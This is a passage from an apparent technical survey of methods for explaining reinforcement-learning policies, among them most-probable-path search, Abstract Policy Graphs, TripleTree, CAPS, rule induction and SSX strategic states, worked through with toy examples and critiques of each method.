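With α = 0.3, each step moves 30% of the way towards the voltage the agent originally applied. The formula uses the voltages from the original run, so the smoothed controller does not react to the new water levels it causes. The foil policy of van der Waa and colleagues chooses an action based on each state it reaches, which makes it a better model of an agent with different preferences.

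When a user asks for a new controller, the language model has to write its code and sometimes makes errors. Kim and colleagues tested ten such requests in seven trials, with up to ten attempts at each. Without a component to diagnose errors, the system often repeated the same error until it ran out of attempts. Adding that component substantially reduced failures. A more basic requirement is a simulator, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may not exist for a real plant. They accept this limitation because the other methods they considered for showing the agent's expected future would require retraining the agent.

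### Climbing the values

Without a simulator, an investigator may have only a value function and a log of transitions. An obvious way to combine them is value ascent, in which the investigator starts at a state, finds all its successors in the log, moves to the one with the highest value, and repeats until reaching the goal.

Suppose the log comes from training, when the agent was still exploring and tried all three actions at A. It contains transitions from A to four states:

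| Successor of A in the log | V | Action that led there |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | leap |
| C | 0.9 | corridor |
| B | 0.7 | bridge |
| P | 0 | leap |

Value ascent moves from A to D and then to G, D's only successor. Every transition on this path occurred and every value is correct, but the trained agent never leaps.

The first fix is to keep only the transitions produced by the action the current policy would take. At A, this leaves only C as the next state, so the path becomes A, C, D, G. For an actor-critic agent, the action has to come from the actor, not the critic.

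This is enough when each action has a single result. But suppose a badly trained agent does leap at A. The leap leads to D or to the pit, and because D has the higher value, the procedure again draws A, D, G, a route that works one time in ten. The second repair therefore weights the successors by probability. If the log contains 50 leaps and 5 landed on D, the drawing should mark the arrow to D 0.1 and the arrow to the pit 0.9. The counts must come only from times when the agent took that action, because counting every move from A would mix in choices it made while exploring.

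Weighting the successors' values by these probabilities and discounting the result recovers the action values at A, which rank the actions correctly. Once the action is fixed, however, only the probabilities determine where the agent goes. The values can still be used to colour the states on the map, but they cannot replace missing transition data, since different futures can produce the same values, as Yau and colleagues proved.

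### The most likely path as a shortest path

Once the transition probabilities are available, one can look for the single most probable route between two states. The method first combines the policy with the environment to get the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step:

f(s,s′) = Σ π(a|s) · p(s′|s,a), summed over the actions a

The probability of a path is the product of these numbers along it. Suppose the agent's execution at A varies, so it takes the corridor with probability 0.9 and the bridge with probability 0.1. The corridor route then has probability 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9, and the bridge route has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The path to the pit has the remaining probability, 0.03.

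Comparing every path this way would take too long in a larger problem, but taking logarithms turns the task into a standard shortest-path search. Each step is given the weight −ln f(s,s′). Logarithms convert products into sums, so a path's total weight is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the most probable path is the one with the smallest total weight. *Differential Privacy for Markov Chain State Trajectories* (2026) gives this derivation.

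| Route from A to G | Weights of its steps | Total weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| through C and D | 0.105, 0, 0 | 0.105 | 0.9 |
| through B | 2.303, 0.357 | 2.659 | 0.07 |

No probability exceeds 1, so no weight is negative, which allows the use of Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual method for finding shortest routes on a road map. The algorithm repeatedly extends the route with the lowest total weight so far. From A, it reaches C with a total weight of 0.105, continues to D and G without adding any weight, and stops. The corridor has three steps and the bridge has two, but a step with probability 1 has zero weight, so the "shortest" path is the least uncertain one.

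*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* uses this construction to measure how far apart two states are under a policy, as a first step towards finding its version of sub-goals, which it calls strategic states. Computing all these paths is impractical when there are many states, so the method considers only states within N moves of the starting one. With M actions, there could be up to Mᴺ of these. In the paper's small version of Pacman, which has five actions, the number of states grew as if there were only two or three, because different sequences of moves often led to the same state. The method leaves out any goal more than N moves away.

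Dijkstra's algorithm is fast relative to the number of states, but there can be too many states to search. Saulières and colleagues prove that finding the most probable scenario of a given length is W[1]-hard, which implies that the search probably becomes unmanageable as the scenario gets longer. Their proof uses a problem in which the state records every place visited so far, so a map of 50 places can have more than 10¹⁶ states. The shortest-path method is therefore practical for a table of states or a small neighbourhood, but not for every state that a deep network might receive as input.

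### One path can hide the others

The most probable path can still be unlikely. Suppose an agent can follow eight routes under its policy. One ends at X and has probability 0.3, and the other seven end at Y and have probability 0.1 each. Each route's weight is the negative natural log of its probability, which is 1.204 for the route to X and 2.303 for each route to Y. A search for the most probable path therefore returns the route to X, even though the agent ends up at Y 70% of the time.

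Searching only for paths to Y doesn't solve the problem, because the search still returns just one of the seven routes there, which has probability 0.1 and accounts for a seventh of the agent's trips to Y. An agent can easily split its trips among many routes like this in an open space. If it has to go five squares right and five squares up, it can do so in 252 different orders, and if it uses them equally often, each has a probability of about 0.4%.

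Researchers in probabilistic model checking met this difficulty before it arose in explainable reinforcement learning. They verify claims about random systems, such as "the chance of reaching an error is at most 0.5", and when a claim fails they look for the paths responsible. Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, give an example with two branches that both lead to the error, the left with a total probability of 0.4 and the right with 0.6. The system can loop on either branch before moving on, and each number of loops counts as a separate path. The left branch has short loops, so a few paths account for most of its probability, while the right branch's probability is spread over very many paths, none above 0.006. The six most probable paths all go left. An engineer who fixed only the left branch would still have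 an error rate of at least 0.6.

The method solves this by grouping paths that differ only in how they loop. It collapses each set of states that can all reach one another into a single step, computes the probability of leaving it by each exit, and searches the simplified graph. In the example, this produces two groups in the right order, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The same approach could summarize the paths of an agent that wanders around a room before leaving by the north door.

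The alternative is to list paths in order of probability until their total probability is high enough. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, show how to do this with algorithms that find the k shortest paths, and how to limit the number of steps. In the example with X and Y, the first three paths would cover half the probability and all eight would cover all of it. But such lists can become enormous. For a protocol that computers in a ring use to elect a leader, Han and colleagues found that the number of paths required could grow doubly exponentially with inputs such as the number of computers. They then compressed the lists into regular expressions, patterns that can describe a repeated loop in a few symbols.

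If the question is where the agent will end up, nobody needs to list paths. Let h(s) be the probability of eventually reaching a chosen destination from s. It is 1 at the destination, 0 at any other terminal state, and elsewhere

h(s) = Σ f(s,s′) · h(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

For G in the running example, h(B) = 0.7 and h(A) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. The corridor accounts for 0.9 of this, or 93% of the successful runs, so drawing it as the main route is fair here. In the example with X and Y, the same calculation gives 0.3 and 0.7, which corrects the wrong impression.

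Saulières describes a method by Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew that uses the agent's stored experience to estimate its probability of success, such as the probability that it reaches a goal state within eight steps. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies how to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, describes a related calculation for an agent already on its way. The calculation uses the inferred distribution over whole paths to rank the agent's possible destinations after someone has seen its first few steps. For example, an agent that has entered the corridor at A is certain to reach G.

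### Choosing among recorded trajectories

Instead of constructing a path, one can pick a revealing one from those the agent has already taken. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, start with a set of recorded trajectories and the values from the agent's critic, which they store in a table after dividing continuous states into bins. They score each step by multiplying two quantities:

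I(s,a) = [ max Q(s,·) − min Q(s,·) ] × R(s,a)

Each step's score uses two quantities. The first is the gap between the values of the best and worst actions, which HIGHLIGHTS also uses. The second is |V(s) / V(s_final)|, the value of the current state relative to that of the trajectory's last state, which is meant to measure the agent's commitment to its goal. This formula was chosen after several versions were tried. A trajectory's importance is the average score of its steps.

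The procedure ranks the trajectories by outcome and selects the best one. At each state on that trajectory, it then forces a different action and lets the policy continue. If the alternatives turn out worse, they serve as an answer to "Why this path and not another?"

Clifford and colleagues trained agents on two standard control problems and kept trajectories from throughout training, so that the collection contained both good and bad attempts. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-jointed arm up to a given height as quickly as possible. In LunarLander, it lands a spacecraft, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The averages for the top five trajectories under three of their scores were:

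| Score | Acrobot steps | LunarLander steps | LunarLander reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| value gap alone | 70.0 | 1000.0 | 116.87 |
| gap × relative advantage of the chosen action | 70.0 | 433.2 | 188.12 |
| gap × closeness to the goal | 68.8 | 319.2 | 207.13 |

The difference is negligible in Acrobot but large in LunarLander, where the value gap alone selected five flights that ran out of time and the combined score selected successful landings. Clifford and colleagues also forced deviations from the chosen trajectories. In Acrobot, every alternative to the trajectory chosen by the combined score took longer, while some alternatives to the one chosen by the value gap alone were faster. LunarLander rewards followed the same pattern.

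The deviation test can mistake luck for a good decision. The procedure picks a run that went well, and if chance played any part in that, a new run from the same state will tend to do worse whatever action it starts with. Also repeating the original action from each state would separate the effect of the decision from that of chance.

The formula itself is also odd. It is written as a score for a state and an action, but neither the gap nor the closeness term depends on the action taken. In the running example, a choice exists only at A, where the gap is 0.72, so every other step scores 0. Terminal states have a value of 0, so s_final has to be the last state in which the agent acts. The corridor trajectory then has an importance of 0.72 × 0.81 / 3 = 0.19. Crossing the bridge gets 0.42, whether the agent reaches G or falls. Leaping straight into the pit gets the highest score, 0.72, because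 A is the only state in the average. Zeros lower the average less in problems where every state offers a choice. The later selection by outcome would discard the leap if a better trajectory were near the top, but then the outcome, rather than the importance score, would rule out the leap.

The closeness term can even measure the opposite of closeness. In Acrobot, each step before the goal gives a reward of -1, so accurate values are negative and approach 0 as the arm nears its target. The ratio |V(s) / V(s_final)| is then largest when the agent is furthest away.

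*Know your Trajectory* evaluates a trajectory by the values of its states. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) instead test the effect of removing a kind of behaviour. They cut an agent's trajectories into 20-step segments, group similar segments, and train substitute policies on the data with one group left out each time. If leaving out a group makes the substitutes earn less of one reward and more of another, that group probably matters to how the agent balances the two. This bases importance on a measurable effect, but the effect is on the substitute policies, which only imitate the agent.

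Clifford and colleagues report that their ranking is less useful when all the trajectories come from a fully trained agent, because most of them are then nearly identical in quality. This is a serious limitation for post-hoc explanation, since people usually want to understand the fully trained agent. Including trajectories from earlier versions of the policy avoids the problem, but the top-ranked trajectory may then come from one of those versions. For a trained agent, they suggest instead finding the few critical states in a single good trajectory and generating alternatives only from those states.

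## Grouping states by value to draw a graph of the policy

A trajectory shows what an agent does from one starting point, so seeing what it does from any starting point requires a graph of the whole policy. A graph with one node for every state would be unreadable, since a task with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion states. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) shrink the graph by merging states that the agent treats alike. Each node in the resulting Abstract Policy Graph is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow gives the probability that this action takes the agent from one group to another.

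Ideally, two states would share a node only if the agent was expected to take the same actions from both at every future step. Checking this directly would mean working out the future of every state, so Topin and Veloso compare the states' values instead. A trained agent usually has an estimate of V, and two states with similar values probably lead to similar rewards. Most of the method's weaknesses come from using values as a substitute for future actions.

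### How the algorithm builds the graph

The algorithm needs a deterministic policy, a learned value function and a set of recorded transitions, which can come from training. It also needs binary features, such as "the agent has item 3". If a task doesn't have them, someone has to define them, though the policy and value function can still use the original inputs.

The first step discards every transition whose action differs from the one the policy would take now. The same filter kept the leap out of the route from A in value ascent. The algorithm then sorts the remaining transitions into one group per action and measures how much each feature matters to the values in each group:

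I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

Here c is the group, p₀ and p₁ are the shares of its transitions that start in states without and with feature f, and q₀ and q₁ are the mean values of those two sets of starting states. The algorithm finds the group and feature with the largest absolute importance. If that importance exceeds a threshold ε, the algorithm splits the group in two on that feature and recalculates the importances in both halves. It repeats this until no absolute importance exceeds ε.

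The probability on each arrow is the fraction of a group's transitions that lead to the other group. If 30 of a group's 40 transitions lead to states in another group, the arrow between them gets a probability of 0.75. Every transition that ends an episode leads to the same end node. In the running example this would merge the goal with the pit, so the graph of an agent that takes the bridge would show it going from B to the end with probability 1. Drawing separate end nodes for success and failure would fix this.

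Measuring the importances in a group takes one pass through its transitions, with one update per feature. After a split, the chosen feature is constant in both halves and can't cause another split there, so each transition goes through at most about as many passes as there are features. The worst-case running time is therefore

O(|F|² · n)

for |F| features and n transitions. Doubling the number of transitions doubles the work, and doubling the number of features quadruples it.

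The importance formula comes from *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009), which aimed to rank features for any trained predictor. It defines a feature's importance as the standard deviation of the average prediction as the feature varies, which reduces to the formula above when the feature is binary. Topin and Veloso interpret the result as the expected change in value when a feature switches from 0 to 1, so they suggest setting ε to the smallest gap between the values of the best and second-best actions.

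The importance is at most half the difference between the two means, because the square root in the formula is never more than ½. For rare features, the square root is much smaller. If a feature is present in 1% of a group's transitions, it is about 0.1, so the feature has to change the mean value by about ten times ε before the algorithm splits on it. The algorithm can therefore leave a rare hazard in a large group of safe states.

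### The four-item production task

Topin and Veloso test the method on PrereqWorld, an abstract factory in which an agent makes items out of other items and can hold only one of each. Their small illustration has four items, and the task is to make item 1. Items 1 and 2 each require items 3 and 4, item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Making an item uses up its ingredients. Each action is numbered after the item it makes, so a4 makes item 4. Each action brings a reward of −1, except the one that finishes the task, which brings 0, and rewards are not discounted.

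An agent that starts with nothing does best with the sequence a4, a3, a4, a1. It makes item 4, uses it up to make item 3, makes another item 4, and combines the two into item 1.

| Items held | Best action | Value | Items held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a4 | −3 | 4 |
| 4 | a3 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | a4 | −1 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 and 4 | a1 | 0 | 1 (task finished) |

The agent might also start with item 2, which gives four more states. Item 2 doesn't help make item 1, so these states have the same actions and values as the four in the table.

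The algorithm begins with one group for each of a4, a3 and a1. The a4 group contains the states without item 3, which have value −3, and those with it, which have value −1. Holding item 2 doesn't change the mean value, so its importance is 0. Item 3 changes the mean by 2, and half the states have it, so its importance is 2 × ½ = 1. If the algorithm splits on item 3, the graph becomes a chain in which the agent makes item 4, then item 3, then item 4 again, and finally item 1. Items 4 and 3 are the sub-goals on this route. The chain also shows that the agent has to make item 4 twice, which a list of required items would not show.

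Topin and Veloso set ε to 1 in their experiments. The split doesn't happen at that threshold, because the importance has to exceed ε. No mix of transitions can raise it above 1, since the gap is exactly 2 and the square root is at most ½. If the eight states are equally common, the graph has a single a4 node with arrows to a3 and a1, each with probability 0.5. A reader would conclude that an agent with nothing has an even chance of making item 1 immediately after its first item 4, which the task's rules forbid. Any positive threshold below 1 gives the correct chain. Topin and Veloso report consistently correct predictions for larger deterministic tasks, so perhaps such ties were rare there, or their code handled them differently.

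The graph can also explain a single state by listing the features that the algorithm split on to form its node. According to Topin and Veloso, the agent ignores changes in the other features. In the correct chain, the only feature listed for the first node is the absence of item 3, yet giving the agent item 4 would change its action from a4 to a3. The algorithm never splits on item 4 here because every state in the a4 group lacks it. A complete description of a node must therefore include the features that are the same throughout the group. Topin and Veloso seem to do this in an example from an eight-item task, where they describe a node by the two ingredients of item 1.

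### What the experiments measured

Topin and Veloso computed all their policies and values by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to a known model of the task until the values stop changing. They used no deep learning, and the values were essentially exact. The experiments therefore test how well the graph summarizes a solved task, but they don't show how a neural network's errors would affect the method.

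Topin and Veloso generated 100 random production tasks for each data point. In the first experiment, the tasks had 15 items and therefore 32,768 states. They built each graph from only some of the non-terminal states, then checked whether it correctly identified the important features in 1,000 states per task. Graphs built from 10% of the states were right over 93% of the time, and those built from 80% were right 98.7% of the time for both deterministic and stochastic tasks. They attribute the remaining errors to the order in which the greedy algorithm splits. These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how many features matter in a typical state, because if only a few do, marking every feature unimportant would also score well.

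The second experiment tested prediction, which matters more for a path explanation. The researchers built graphs from half the non-terminal states, used them to predict the distribution of the agent's actions n steps ahead, and compared the predictions with the true distribution. In stochastic tasks, where making an item only sometimes used up its ingredients, accuracy fell steadily as n increased.

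The corridor shows how merging states can cause such errors. Suppose the agent goes "forward" at both C and D, which differ in one feature. Their values are 0.9 and 1, so the feature's importance is 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. If ε is set to the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions, which is 0.18 at A, the algorithm puts C and D in one node. Half of the node's transitions lead back to it and half lead to the end. The agent always takes two steps to reach the end from C, but the graph gives it a 50% chance of finishing in one step and a 25% chance of needing more than two. This happens because the graph doesn't distinguish between the ways the agent can reach a node. Topin and Veloso acknowledge this as a simplifying assumption, and the errors it causes can build up over a long path.

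For the third experiment, Topin and Veloso counted the nodes in graphs of tasks with between 32 and 1,073,741,824 states. Each additional item doubled the number of states, while the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. They suggest that a graph's size depends mostly on how many actions the task takes. The task design helped keep the graphs small, because the researchers kept the expected number of actions close to twice the number of items. Even small graphs required a lot of data, since they again used half of the non-terminal states, or about 268 million transitions for the largest tasks.

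### Equal values can hide different futures

Production tasks suit the method because a state's value is closely tied to how many steps remain. Two hypothetical cases, neither from Topin and Veloso, show what can happen in other tasks.

In the first example, an agent goes forward in only two states, a hall and a patch of ice, and a feature records whether the agent is on ice. Going forward from the hall always takes it to a corner, and two more steps, also certain, take it into the goal for a reward of 1. Going forward from the ice takes it straight to the goal with probability 0.81 and into a pit otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, both states have a value of 0.81.

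Since the means are equal, the ice feature has an importance of 0, and no threshold will make the algorithm split on it. If the two states are equally common and the graph has separate end nodes, the merged node has these arrows:

| Destination | Merged node | True probability from the hall | True probability from the ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| corner | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| goal | 0.405 | 0 | 0.81 |
| pit | 0.095 | 0 | 0.19 |

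A safety officer would see a 9.5% risk of falling in the hall, where the agent can't fall, and half the real risk on the ice. Collecting more transitions would only make these averages more precise. The node also fails Topin and Veloso's ideal, because after going forward, an agent in the hall has two more actions to take, while for an agent on the ice the episode is over.

Bisimulation, a stricter rule for merging states, would keep the hall and the ice in separate groups, but it would also produce more groups overall. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that bisimulation requires states to match in both rewards and transitions, whereas clustering by action values requires only that the values match.

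### When a feature matters only in combination

In the second hypothetical case, a corridor has a light with a switch at each end, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. The agent walks forward whether or not the light is on, but it is more likely to trip in the dark. Its features record the positions of the switches and not the light itself. All four combinations are equally common, and the values are:

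| | Switch B down | Switch B up | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch A down | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Switch A up | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

The mean is 0.6 whichever way either switch points, so both features have zero importance and the algorithm stops, leaving lit and dark corridors in the same node. If it had split on switch A anyway, switch B would have had an importance of 0.6 × ½ = 0.3 in each half, and a second split would have separated the lit corridors from the dark ones.

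The failure depends on the balance. If switch A were up 70% of the time and independent of switch B, the mean value would be 0.72 with switch B down and 0.48 with it up. Switch B would then have an importance of 0.12, which might be enough to start the splitting.

Decision tree researchers call this pattern XOR, or parity. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) points out that a tree with four leaves represents it perfectly, but that an algorithm that chooses splits by correlation might build a tree exponentially large in the number of features before its accuracy beats chance. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that a greedy tree's expected error on XOR stays close to that of always predicting the average unless the sample is exponentially large in the number of features.

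One remedy is lookahead, which judges a split by what later splits could achieve. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) illustrates it with XOR. Looking two splits ahead would separate the lit corridors from the dark ones. Another remedy is to add features that combine existing ones, since the measure from Zien and colleagues also applies to combinations. A new feature for "exactly one switch is up" would have an importance of 0.3 and trigger the split immediately. But adding a feature for each of the 105 possible pairs would raise the total from 15 to 120. Because the running time grows with the square of that number, the worst case would become 64 times slower. A pattern that depends on three features could still go unnoticed.

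### Adding state changes to the grouping

Grouping states by what happens next, as well as by value, would separate the hall from the ice. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) does this with a decision tree whose leaves are the abstract states. The method needs only an ordered record of states, actions and rewards, so it also works on an agent whose policy and critic are inaccessible. The features can be numbers, such as position and speed, which the tree splits at thresholds.

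TripleTree computes two further quantities for each recorded step. One is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. The other is the change in each feature from this step to the next. It then looks for splits that make the states on each side more alike in action, value and state change. If G_A, G_V and G_D are the reductions in variability that a split achieves for these three, each divided by the variability in the whole dataset, the split's score is

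θ_A · G_A + θ_V · G_V + θ_D · G_D

The user chooses the weights θ. Setting two of them to zero gives a tree that models only the policy, only the values or only the movement. The algorithm repeatedly splits the leaf with the most total variability until the tree reaches a set number of leaves.

Splitting on a binary feature reduces the variance of the values by p₀ · p₁ · (q₀ − q₁)². This is the square of Topin and Veloso's importance measure, so with the same values both methods would rank a group's binary features in the same order. A TripleTree that used only values would therefore also have trouble separating the hall from the ice. The state-change term solves this if the features include position, because the agent moves from the hall to the corner and from the ice to the goal or the pit.

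The switches are harder for TripleTree to handle, because if the agent's next step looks the same in the light and the dark, no split on a single switch improves any of the three terms. TripleTree would keep splitting until it reached its limit on leaves, so it might split on a switch by chance or on something irrelevant.

Because TripleTree uses observed rewards instead of the critic, it cannot reveal where the critic's estimates differ from what happened to the agent. Chance also adds to the variability that the algorithm tries to reduce. From the ice, the discounted return is either 1 or 0, depending on whether the agent falls. If the fall is purely random, no split can reduce that variation, but the algorithm may still make many of its splits there.

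### Moving between leaves

TripleTree counts transitions by visit. A visit begins when the agent enters a leaf and ends when it moves to another leaf or the episode finishes. For each leaf, the method records what share of visits ended with a move to each of the other leaves and how long those visits lasted on average.

Suppose the agent visits a leaf twice, staying nine steps before moving to X the first time and one step before moving to Y the second. The agent moves to X in half of its visits, but X would get 90% if each step were counted separately according to where its visit ended. In the corridor example, where C and D share a node, TripleTree would record that every visit lasts two steps and ends at the goal. This describes the agent's behaviour better than an Abstract Policy Graph's 50% chance of staying at each step.

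To draw a route, Bewley and Lawry use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the most probable sequence of leaves between a start and an end. They then fit a line through those leaves so that its direction in each leaf matches the average state change there as closely as possible. The line may follow a route that never occurred in the data. They describe the line as realistic, but say that fitting it takes a lot of computation and can get stuck on a poor solution. Joining leaves can also create routes that the agent never takes. For example, if every trip that enters a leaf from the north exits to the east, and every trip from the south exits to the west, the probabilities still allow a route from north to west.

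Bewley and Lawry first tested the tree on a simulated car on a straight road with a wall at each end. They used near-optimal policies for four different reward schemes, recorded 10,000 steps for each, and grew trees with up to 200 leaves. With equal weights on action, value and state change, a tree eventually predicted actions and state changes almost as well as trees built to predict only one of them. It did noticeably worse on value, because value often varied within regions where the agent acted and moved in the same way. A graph that describes behaviour compactly may therefore represent value only roughly.

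Bewley and Lawry's second test used a deep reinforcement learning agent, trained with an actor-critic method on LunarLander. Using 100,000 observations, they selected a tree with 450 leaves. Its prediction errors stayed well above zero, especially for state changes, but the tree revealed a flaw in the policy. The task is symmetrical, yet the agent did better when it approached from the left. Its approaches from the right were wider and sometimes missed the landing zone, so the craft then had to shuffle along the ground. When tilted to the right, it also tended to overshoot as it straightened up. A diagram of 450 nodes would be unreadable, so Bewley and Lawry found these patterns by plotting two features at a time and drawing many simulated routes together.

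### Keeping the graph small enough to read

*CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) argues that Abstract Policy Graphs quickly grow too large when policies are stochastic or environments are big, and that their nodes are hard to interpret without labels. CAPS clusters at most 500 recorded steps by state, action and value. It estimates the arrows much as Topin and Veloso do, but puts the actions on the arrows because the agent may take several actions within one node. The user supplies phrases such as "car on the right", which CAPS combines into labels for the nodes. McCalmone and colleagues tested CAPS on deep policies in five environments and found that its graphs matched the agents about as accurately as earlier methods did.

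The clusters form a tree, and cutting it at different heights gives graphs of different sizes. CAPS chooses the height that minimizes the sum of three penalties: one for nodes whose values don't fit those of their successors, one for nodes that mix different actions, and one for the number of nodes. As printed, the value penalty compares a node's mean value with the discounted mean values of its successors but leaves out the reward collected on the way. In the corridor, D has a value of 1 and leads to G, which has a value of 0. The formula would count this as a large error even though both values are correct. Including the reward, as the Bellman equation does, would remove the false penalty.

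Other researchers have attached stated desires to the nodes of policy graphs, or rebuilt agents from the graphs to see how well they perform.

### Rules without routes

A policy can also be summarized as logical rules instead of a graph. In July 2026, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, used a program called ILASP to find short rules that reproduce an agent's recorded choices. Under one rule from a simulated warehouse where two agents deliver shelves, an agent carrying nothing moves forward if a shelf that is ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north. The user has to define terms such as "carrying nothing" and "shelf to the north" beforehand.

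Veronese and colleagues measure how well the rules fit with an activation rate. For each action, this is how often the rules produce it when the agent takes it. In the warehouse, the rate for the full set of rules rose from around 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%, so the rules missed most of what the agents did. The rules captured shelf loading much better than movement, which the researchers attribute to the many interchangeable ways of getting around. The rate doesn't fall when a rule applies but the agent does something else, so a rule to move forward in every situation would score 100% for that action.

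The rules resemble the nodes of an Abstract Policy Graph, since both give the conditions under which the agent takes an action. But the method of Veronese and colleagues uses neither values nor transitions, so its rules have no arrows between them. In the production task, one such rule could be that the agent makes item 4 when it has none, and another that it makes item 3 when it has item 4 but not item 3. A reader who knew the task could work out the route from these rules, but the rules don't show that making item 3 uses up item 4. Veronese and colleagues leave temporal and sequential dependencies to future work.

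## Finding the sub-goals a policy passes through

A policy graph can show every route an agent takes without showing which states on those routes matter most. Sub-goals were easy to pick out by eye in the short chain for the production task, but not among TripleTree's 450 leaves for LunarLander. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu) finds sub-goals by searching for states that many of the agent's likely paths share. Its method, Strategic State eXplanation (SSX), needs the trained policy and a way to simulate transitions, but no value estimates.

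SSX first finds the maximum-likelihood path between every pair of states and records its probability, L(s,s′). It then divides the states into clusters, called meta-states, and picks a few "strategic states" from each cluster as the agent's sub-goals. SSX groups states that the agent readily moves between, whereas an Abstract Policy Graph groups states by the action the agent takes in them.

### Clustering states by likely paths

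Spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing a network into well-connected parts, does most of the grouping. It uses the path probabilities to give each state new coordinates that place states joined by likely paths close together. Two squares on opposite sides of a wall touch on the map but can be far apart in these coordinates.

SSX adds a count of outgoing paths. For a state s and a cluster Φ, out(s,Φ) is the number of maximum-likelihood paths that start at another state in Φ, end outside Φ and pass through s. The clustering minimizes

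Σ [ (s − c_Φ)² − η · out(s,Φ) ], summed over the clusters Φ and the states s in each

Here s is the state's coordinates, c_Φ is the centre of its cluster, and η sets the weight of the count. The squared distance keeps clusters compact. The count favours adding a state to a cluster if many paths out of that cluster run through the state, so a doorway tends to be grouped with the room it leads out of.

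The algorithm assigns states to clusters at random, then repeatedly moves each state to the cluster where its score is lowest and recomputes the centres. Luss and colleagues say this converges because the objective falls in every round, but that is less certain than in ordinary clustering because moving states also changes the counts. They found the method stable for η up to 5. The user sets the number of clusters, and Luss and colleagues chose numbers that made sense to people.

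### Choosing the strategic states

Within each cluster, SSX looks for states g₁, …, g_m that maximize

Σ out(g_i,Φ) − λ · Σ max( L(g_i,g_j), L(g_j,g_i) ), with the second sum over pairs of chosen states

The count favours states on many outgoing paths. The penalty, weighted by λ, discourages choosing two states with a likely path between them. The paper describes L only as the "value" of the path, but the penalty spreads the states out only if L is a probability, because penalizing path length would push them together. The goal is the only strategic state in its cluster.

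Suppose a room has 25 squares, with 75 more outside it, and the policy gives every move at least a small probability. The most likely paths to 50 of the outside squares leave by the east door, and the paths to the other 25 leave by the north door. The east door then lies on 24 × 50 = 1,200 outgoing paths, so SSX picks it first. With λ = 50, the value used for the four-rooms game below, two candidates for second place compare as follows:

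| Candidate | Outgoing paths | L with the east door | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| square in front of the east door | at least 1,150 | 0.9 | at least 1,105 |
| north door | 600 | 0.1 | 595 |

The formula would therefore pick the square in front of the east door, from which the reader would learn almost nothing new. SSX seems to avoid this because a note in the paper's appendix defines a strategic state as the last state on a path before it leaves the cluster. That definition rules out the square in front of the east door, so SSX would pick the north door instead. The penalty alone would have even less effect in the paper's Pacman and Pong experiments, where λ was 0.1. A penalty that small can only break ties, unless the code rescales the counts.

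Luss and colleagues prove that the objective is submodular, which means a state adds less the more states the set already contains. The square in front of the east door adds 1,150 on its own but only 1,105 once the east door is in the set. SSX can therefore build the set greedily, adding whichever state helps most at each step. Picking five states out of 25 this way takes 115 evaluations, compared with 53,130 for checking every set of five. Submodularity also makes it reasonable to stop early, because a state that would add little now cannot add more later.

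Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible score when the objective is submodular and never falls as the set grows. SSX's objective can fall, because the penalty for a new state may exceed its count, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The paper states no bound of its own.

### Doors, keys and ghosts

The clearest result comes from Four Rooms, an 11×11 grid in which an agent walks through doorways to a goal in the upper-right room. When Luss and colleagues asked for four clusters, SSX recovered the rooms almost exactly, although its only information about the layout was which squares the policy connects. The strategic states were the doors, and in the two rooms next to the goal's room, the top-ranked door led straight into it. The researchers compared SSX with VIPER, which summarizes a policy as a decision tree. VIPER grouped squares by action, so the squares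 where the agent moves up formed one group scattered across the map.

Four Rooms is small enough for SSX to process every state. In the other games, it searches only within N moves of the starting state, so it finds only nearby sub-goals. In Door-Key, for example, an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. The researchers trained one convolutional network on a version with a locked door, which the agent has to open with a key, and another on a version with an unlocked door. They set N to 6 and ran SSX at several points along a path. With the locked door, the strategic states showed the agent facing the key, then holding it, then using it to open the door. With the unlocked door, they showed the agent facing the door, then going through it, then reaching the goal. An explanation from early on the locked-door path ends with the agent facing the key, because holding it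 is more than six moves away.

In a small Pacman game, the researchers trained one policy to eat all the food (EAT) and another to hunt the ghost (HUNT), which Pacman can eat only after swallowing a pill. The EAT policy's strategic states showed Pacman clearing food and ignoring the pill. In one, Pacman risked being eaten to reach more food. The HUNT policy's strategic states showed Pacman chasing the ghost after taking the pill, or backing away over squares it had already cleared while the ghost was near the pill. These descriptions are the researchers' own interpretations of pictures of the states, but participants in their user study could also use such pictures to tell the policies apart.

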